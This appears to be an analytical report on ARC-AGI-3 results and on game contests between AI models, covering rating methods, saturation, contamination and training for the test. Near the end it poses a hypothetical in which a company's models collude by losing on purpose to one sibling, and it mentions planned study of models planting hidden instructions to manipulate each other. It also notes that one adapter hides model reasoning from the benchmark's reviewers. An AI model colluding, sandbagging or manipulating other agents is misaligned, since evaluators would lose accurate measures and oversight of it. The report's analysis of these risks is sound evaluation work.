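Results from the two harnesses suggest that the new model contributed more to the rise than the software did. The score rose by 91 points between GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness and GPT-6 Astra with the adapter, both at maximum effort. Changing the model first adds 55 points, and adding the adapter then contributes the other 36. The split is somewhat different if the software changes first. On the public games, OpenAI's settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points. If they would have done the same on the semi-private games, the new model accounts for 66 of the 91 points.

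It is harder to tell whether the newer models are generally more able or have practised on games like these. The method that ARC Prize suspected with the puzzles would work here too, because the public games show the format, a program can generate imitations, and the game shows when the player has won. Developers had five months between the launch and GPT-6 Astra, and the preview games had been public since July 2025. ARC Prize tries to keep systems trained this way off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect what a company trained on.

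Some evidence suggests that the improvement reflects general ability. Several companies' models improved within months, at the same time as the breakthroughs in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra can also win at the Slay the Spire sequel, which looks nothing like ARC's games. Even GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in that game in July, although this was a single demonstration in Codex.

GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest that it analysed the games instead of recalling them. It invented a compact notation for each game, listing where objects were, which control moved what and in which order to act. ARC Prize also tested it in PRO-LONG, a research harness that let it write code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, then compared its predictions with what happened. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive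 for building such explicit models of a game's rules, and sees the robustness of that ability as the key open question. However, a model could learn to take notes like these by practising on thousands of similar games.

Agents in the offline competition have scored above 70% without a leading model. Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on the fully private games. At the competition's halfway point in June, the same team had led with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code, according to ARC Prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard while running an open Qwen model on a single graphics card for nine hours. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a few actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out, so this information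 isn't lost when the model's working memory fills up.

Other small or cheap models have very low scores on ARC Prize's results page. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. The comparison is rough, because the competition uses different games and the page doesn't include the Qwen model. But the gap is so large that good engineering for this kind of game must account for much of the competition entries' success. This also overturns ARC Prize's conclusion from the spring that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

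The competition result also makes leaks a less likely explanation for the general rise. Companies never receive the fully private games, but they do receive the semi-private ones, and GPT-6 Astra alone was tested on that set in 12 configurations. If a company broke its agreement and kept the data, a model could learn winning sequences of moves, which would work every time because the games never vary.

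Two further experiments would help separate ability from practice. ARC Prize could run models from before March 2026 with the adapter, since their developers had only the preview games to imitate. It could also give the newest models games with a different kind of screen and controls. A model that had learned to explore and test ideas in general would do nearly as well on these as on the current games, unlike one that had only practised on coloured grids.

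ARC Prize found Gemini 3's colour code slip by reading the model's reasoning. Similar slips will be harder to find with OpenAI's adapter, which passes the reasoning from one move to the next in a form that ARC Prize can't read.

### Fewer actions than people

At maximum effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to stay more efficient than AI, thinking that a model able to finish a game would still need many more actions than a person to explore it.

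ARC Prize now describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model, once it understands how a game works, plays about as efficiently as people do. Brute-force methods still waste actions. The scoring rule was therefore useful against brute force, but among the best models it adds little to a count of completed levels.

The baseline is the median among ordinary volunteers, so a model can beat it without beating the best people. For every level, ARC Prize also recorded the fewest actions that any tester needed on a first attempt, and estimated the fewest that a player who already knew the rules would need. If it scored models against either of these stricter standards, GPT-6 Astra would probably score below 100%, and the same games could separate the leading models for longer.

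People are also still much cheaper. The adapter run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. Since the score doesn't count thinking, a model can consider thousands of possible moves before making one, and only the separate cost figure includes that expense.

### How saturated is it?

With the adapter, the leading models score between 97% and 100% on 55 ARC-AGI-3 games, so the benchmark is saturated and can no longer rank them. In the standard harness, models of the same generation score between 49.8% and 81.2% on the same games, so the games are still useful for comparing models there.

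Scores in the standard harness are imprecise, however. Suppose a model's scores on individual games have a standard deviation of 40 points, which is plausible if it masters some games and scores near zero on others. The standard error over 55 games is then 40/√55, or 5.4 points, and the 95% interval is nearly ±11 points. Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore be due to chance, unless a game-by-game comparison shows otherwise.

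ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so chance in the model's answers adds to the uncertainty. One of GPT-6 Astra's standard results looks odd, because it scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort but 35.2% with none. Repeating the runs would help, but GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, although ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000.

ARC-AGI-3 also still separates weaker models from stronger ones, even when the weaker models do well on the older puzzles. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, but both scored under 10% on ARC-AGI-3's games. Either exploring an unknown game requires abilities that the puzzles don't test, or practice inflated the puzzle scores.

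Novelty did not make the ARC-AGI benchmarks last long. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3's result. ARC-AGI-2 was 15 months old when Claude Fable 5 scored 89% in June 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached 99.9% less than six months after its launch.

### Other sources of new games

AI GameStore and OmniGameArena, two other game collections from 2026, deal with familiarity differently. AI GameStore adapts games that people already play, which gives it a large supply of material and covers a much wider range of human skills than ARC's silent, turn-based grids. But, as with Pokémon, a model's training data may already cover the original game.

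OmniGameArena uses new games and checks whether models can name them from screenshots, a test that two older collections failed. Any game benchmark could easily adopt this test. But a model that can't name a game may still have been trained on hundreds of similar ones, so the test can't settle the remaining question about ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize intends to stay ahead of the models by replacing its benchmark about once a year. Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. A program can score the games in ARC-AGI-3 because they all have fixed rules and a definite end. New ideas can't be checked against a list of winning positions, so ARC Prize will need either another way to recognise success or tasks in which a new idea leads to a result that a program can check.

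## Does making models play each other keep a test useful?

Contests between models can still separate the leaders after fixed tests no longer do. Fifteen months after Google opened its Kaggle Game Arena, the top model there was still clearly ahead of the second. But a rating compares a model only with the opponents it has played, so by itself it can't show how much models have improved. Developers can also train for a contest, and some games have a ceiling that perfect players would reach.

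### A test with no top mark

Murphy (2026) argues in *Agent Island* that a contest is unlikely to saturate, partly because a better player can always beat the current champion, while exam scores stop at 100%. Opponents also supply some of the new problems that question writers would otherwise have to write, because each opponent leads a player into different positions. A model can't simply replay a remembered solution when the next position depends on another player's choice.

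*Werewolf Arena* (2024) argued that contests between models prevent contamination, stay relevant as models improve and need no human labelling. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced Game Arena in August 2025, added that a game gets harder as the opponents get smarter. Vals AI, whose *Poker Agent* test had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, describes poker as difficult to game.

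### How wins become ratings

Most contests between two players use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength γ. The probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in 75% of games. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the results, usually counting a draw as half a win. Beating a strong opponent raises a player's estimated strength more than beating a weak one.

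Elo ratings put the same strengths on a more familiar scale, with R = 400 log₁₀ γ. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of games, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to games with more players. If player i has skill λᵢ, its chance of winning is

P(i wins) = λᵢ / (sum of the skills of everyone in the game).

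Seven equal players would each win one game in seven.

### Agent Island

Agent Island is based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven randomly chosen models play under anonymous labels. In each of five rounds, they talk privately in pairs, make a speech to the group and vote one player out. The two survivors then make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner, so a player that betrays others to survive may need their votes to win.

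Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, while an average player would win about 14%. Its estimated skill was 5.64, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 7.97. GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex third with 2.86.

In a two-player game, GPT-5.5 would beat second-placed GPT-5.2 about 64% of the time (5.64 / (5.64 + 3.10)), but this was never tested because every game had seven players. Against six opponents as good as GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 would win only 23% of games, though still more than any one of them. GPT-5.5 is almost certainly a better player than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex could easily be chance.

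These ratings have a problem, because in the final votes models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points, and Murphy found no clear effect for Anthropic's. The players had anonymous labels, so the voters may have been responding to a familiar style of argument.

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that a player's skill stays the same whoever else is in the game. If jurors favour their own provider's models, this assumption is false. Adding more OpenAI models to the pool would then raise the ratings of the OpenAI models already in it, even though they had not become more persuasive.

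The bias has a limited effect on any one game. If a final is otherwise even and one of the five jurors shares a provider with a finalist, that juror's vote decides the result only when the other four split evenly, which happens 37.5% of the time. An 8.3-point bias would then raise the finalist's chance of winning by about 3 points. The bias can't explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, because both models come from OpenAI, but it makes comparisons between companies less reliable.

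### Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, which Google owns, opened Game Arena with a chess knockout between eight models. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Four games are weak evidence because, without draws, one of two equal players would win all four about one time in eight. The ranking came from more than 40 separate games between each pair of models. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives o3 an estimated human rating of 1686 and Grok 4 one of 1395, while a leading tournament for chess programs requires about 3000.

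In February 2026, the platform added poker and Werewolf (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Werewolf is played entirely through conversation, and villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. A model has to detect lies as a villager and tell them as a werewolf. Game Arena ranked the players by a separate "Equilibrium Rating". Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both Werewolf and chess. The top eight models on the poker leaderboard also played a knockout tournament.

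By November, Game Arena had a combined ranking of 39 models in ten games, not including Werewolf. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, based it on 147,015 matches and gave every game the same total weight, so that games with more matches would not dominate. This table shows the top five models and three others.

| Model | All ten games | Chess | Checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
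| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 1648 | 1375 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 1372 | 1076 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 1315 | 1319 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 1437 | 1328 |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 1245 | 1119 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 248 | 693 | 1162 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 | 1134 | 878 |
| o3 | 165 | 931 | 987 |

Each column has its own zero point, so Gemini 4 Carbon's 1648 in chess doesn't mean it plays worse than o3 did in 2025. Carbon's overall lead of 63 points over Gemini 4 Argon implies it would win 59% of their games. The 95% intervals extend only about 8 points each way, so the lead is not due to chance in the matches.

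The overall rating can hide large differences between games. It predicts that Claude Opus 5 would beat GPT-5.6 Sol 54% of the time, but the chess ratings predict that Sol would win 93% of their chess games, and the checkers ratings predict that Opus would win 84% of their checkers games. The overall rating is therefore little help in choosing between these two models.

Contests also cost more as the pool grows, because each new model has to play many opponents. Game Arena saves money by playing fewer matches between models whose order is already clear. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 96% of their allowed matches, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. Even so, the 39-model ranking cost about $1.4 million at list prices, including $639,000 to add the latest 16 models.

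### Why poker needs so many hands

Poker made up 72.5% of the cost. A weak player can win a large pot with lucky cards, so it takes a long time for skill to show. Players measure their profit in big blinds, the compulsory bet that sets the stakes. Suppose a player's result has a standard deviation of 15 big blinds per hand. After n hands, the standard error of the average profit per 100 hands is

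100 × 15 / √n.

In 2015, the poker program Claudico lost to professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. Professionals consider that a huge margin, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance. Assuming a standard deviation of about 150 big blinds per 100 hands, the standard error after 80,000 hands is 5.3 big blinds per 100 hands, and the 95% interval extends about 10 each way. Confirming a 5-blind advantage would take about 350,000 hands.

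Game Arena reduces the effect of luck by dealing the same cards twice with the players' seats swapped, so that both get the good hands. *AIVAT* describes a more elaborate method, which estimates the value of a position before and after each chance event and subtracts the estimated effect of luck from the result. Good and bad luck cancel out on average, so the correction favours neither player even if the estimates are poor. The method can also remove some of the chance in a player's own decisions, but only if the tester knows how likely the player was to choose each action, which companies don't usually reveal for their language models.

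In March, the poker leaderboard still ranked models by average profit, and Claude Opus 4.6 entered in second place with 31.88 big blinds per 100 hands (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). The combined ranking records only who won each 100-hand match, not the size of the win. If each hand has a standard deviation of 15 big blinds, a player with an expected profit of 10 big blinds per match would win only 53% of matches. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5 in 59% of their matches (118 of 200), but even with 200 matches, the 95% interval extends 7 percentage points each way.

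### CodeClash: programs as players

Models can also compete by writing programs that play each other. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), two models each write a program for a game such as tank combat, poker or Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. Each model gets up to 30 steps to edit its code, the programs play, and each model receives the game records before the next round. A tournament lasts 15 rounds, and between rounds a model keeps only what it has saved in its files.

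Eight models from 2025 played 1,680 tournaments in six games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 1389 Elo points, ahead of GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. The ranking varied by game. Sonnet led in Core War with 1641, but in poker it came fourth with 1248 and GPT-5 led with 1599. The models were poor at changing a failing plan. Sonnet won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a defeat.

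A win doesn't always show good play, since a CodeClash model also wins a round if its opponent submits a program that doesn't run. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* uses about 38,000 matches from another collection of games to estimate separately how often a player avoids timeouts and illegal moves, and how well it does in games that finish properly. In an ordinary ranking, a model could climb just by making fewer illegal moves, which is a useful improvement but not better strategy.

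### Can a contest saturate?

A contest saturates when its best players can no longer beat each other. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that picks among the three moves at random with equal probability can expect to break even against anyone. When both players do this, they are at equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only their own play. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, point out that in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, players near equilibrium get indistinguishable results.

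Their experiment with ten fairly small open models included one such game, Colonel Blotto, in which both players divide troops between battlefields. The models' average scores ranged only from 48.5 to 50.6 out of 100. In Cournot Duopoly, where two companies decide how much to produce, the averages ranged from 7.8 to 48.9. The average across all players in Blotto has to be 50, and ten equally poor players would also have similar scores, so the close scores don't prove that the models played well.

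Some Game Arena games have a known ceiling. Perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. In Four in a Row, the first player can force a win, so two perfect players who swapped sides would win one game each. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, showed that two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes is essentially solved. Game Arena uses the no-limit version, which has not been solved.

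In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the next model by 188 points. In checkers, the top three models, Carbon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are already within 56 points of each other, and their 95% intervals overlap. They may be approaching perfect play, or they may just be equally good. Comparing their moves with the known solution to checkers would show which is true, and counting their mistakes would also measure progress without any opponents.

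Murphy acknowledges that Agent Island could saturate in a different way. If new models stop getting better at the game, the top models will beat each other about equally often, even if they all play far below the best possible level.

Mammadli and colleagues suggest favouring games in which both players can gain or lose together, because their equilibria can have very different payoffs. But scores in such games also depend on how readily a model takes risks. In the Chicken Game, each player can dare or back down, and both do badly if both dare. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of games and scored 69.6, while two other versions, one smaller and one larger, never dared and scored about 87. Daring would have scored better against opponents that backed down more often. These games are also noisy. The researchers found that it took about 150 runs per pairing before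 further runs revealed few additional differences.

### Ratings depend on the pool

Suppose that model A beats model B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating, which hides how uneven the match-ups are. If two more models that play just like B join, A wins 60% of its games on average, each B wins 50% and C wins 40%, so A now ranks first even though the original three models play as they did before.

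The Go attacker that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs shows that such cycles can occur. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their combined ranking assumes no cycles. They tried six other ways of combining the games, and at least four of the top five models stayed in the top five each time. This supports the ranking for the current pool of models, but all six methods used the same matches. A tester can reduce the influence of near-copies by giving a group of similar opponents the same total weight as a single opponent.

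Ratings can also change when models join the pool. GPT-5.5 had 310.6 points when Game Arena's ranking covered 23 models and 283.6 after it grew to 39. The new opponents could have caused the drop, as could the updated harness that Game Arena used to retest eight of the older models. To keep the scale steady, Plomecka and colleagues fixed the average rating of 15 models whose set-up had not changed. None of those 15 moved more than one place relative to the others.

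Ratings don't show absolute progress either. If every model improved equally at chess, the ratings would stay the same, so old models have to stay in the pool for comparison. In November's chess ratings, for example, Carbon is 717 points above o3. Adding that to o3's estimated rating of 1686 on the human scale would put Carbon at about 2400. This is only a rough estimate, because Game Arena's set-up has changed and a 100-point gap between language models may not mean the same as one between people.

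### Training for the contest

Developers have plenty of material for training models on public games. A model can practise chess against itself or learn from the moves of a strong chess program, and Game Arena publishes its harnesses and game software. After such practice, the model's rating would still be a correct measure of its chess strength, but it would be weaker evidence of general planning ability.

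Gemini models hold six of the top seven places in chess. Gemini 3.7 Flash is fourth in chess but 12th overall, and Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth in chess but 17th overall. Special training for chess could produce this pattern, but so could a larger share of chess in the general training data. Google runs the contest and has entered eight of the 39 models, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence of cheating. The software is published, so outsiders can repeat matches at their own expense.

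A developer can also buy access to rival models and train against them. In a large pool, learning to beat one rival barely changes the average win rate. Raising the win rate against one of 38 opponents from 50% to 100% adds only 1.3 percentage points. The gain could be much larger if the rivals share a weakness.

Yang and colleagues let three models read each other's Core War programs to test whether they could use knowledge of an opponent. GPT-5's share of rounds won rose by 7.8 points, although it opened its opponent's program in only 12.8% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 99.3% of rounds, and its share fell by 1.8 points. Inspecting an opponent's code didn't clearly help these 2025 models, but newer ones may be better at it.

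Collusion is another risk when one company has several entrants. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon would normally win 80% of its games against the seven other Gemini models. If they all lost to it on purpose, its average win rate over 38 opponents would rise by 3.7 percentage points. None of the studies reports such collusion, but organisers could check for it by recalculating the ranking without matches between models from the same company. Agent Island could exclude jurors who share a provider with a finalist. Murphy plans to study whether groups of models cooperate and whether players use hidden instructions to manipulate each other.

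Organisers also have to limit private testing of many versions, which caused trouble on Chatbot Arena.

### Fixed opponents, old models and new games

Fixed opponents give a contest a stable scale. Yang and colleagues built two ladders of human-written programs, 58 for the game RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. A model must beat each program to face the next. A ladder costs less than a full tournament, and later models can be tested on the same one. No model reached the top of either. Yang and colleagues call GPT-5 mini's rank of 57 out of 58 the best result in RobotRumble. However, the results match the main leaderboard more closely if lower numbers are better, which would put Claude Sonnet 4.5 first with 43.

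However, a ladder has a top mark, and developers can study its programs in advance. Using fixed opponents alongside newer models would keep the scale stable and leave room for top scores to rise.

Ranking models on a combination of games limits how much they can gain from training for one of them. Game Arena's combined ranking covers ten games, so a model trained only for chess improves in just one. Organisers could also add unfamiliar games, but changing the set can change the ranking, so they would need to publish results for the old and new sets separately.

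Archived models are harder to keep. Game Arena retired six models, including o3, in early October 2026 as newer ones arrived. As a result, 293 of the 6,972 possible combinations of two models and a game were never played. The old results still count, and shared opponents can link old models to new ones, just as shared models link old tests to new ones. But each link adds error. If every link has an independent standard error of 10 points, a comparison across four links has a standard error of 20 points.

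Once a company withdraws a model, new models can't play against it, whereas they can take an old exam as long as someone has kept the questions. Murphy published the complete records of all 999 Agent Island games, so others can recalculate the ratings or test a rating model that allows for the voting bias. But they can't find out how GPT-6 Astra would have done against the same players unless those players are still available. All 39 models in Game Arena's ranking come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, so the contest depends on four companies keeping those models online. Including a few open-weight models in every edition would give later testers some of the original opponents to run on their own computers.
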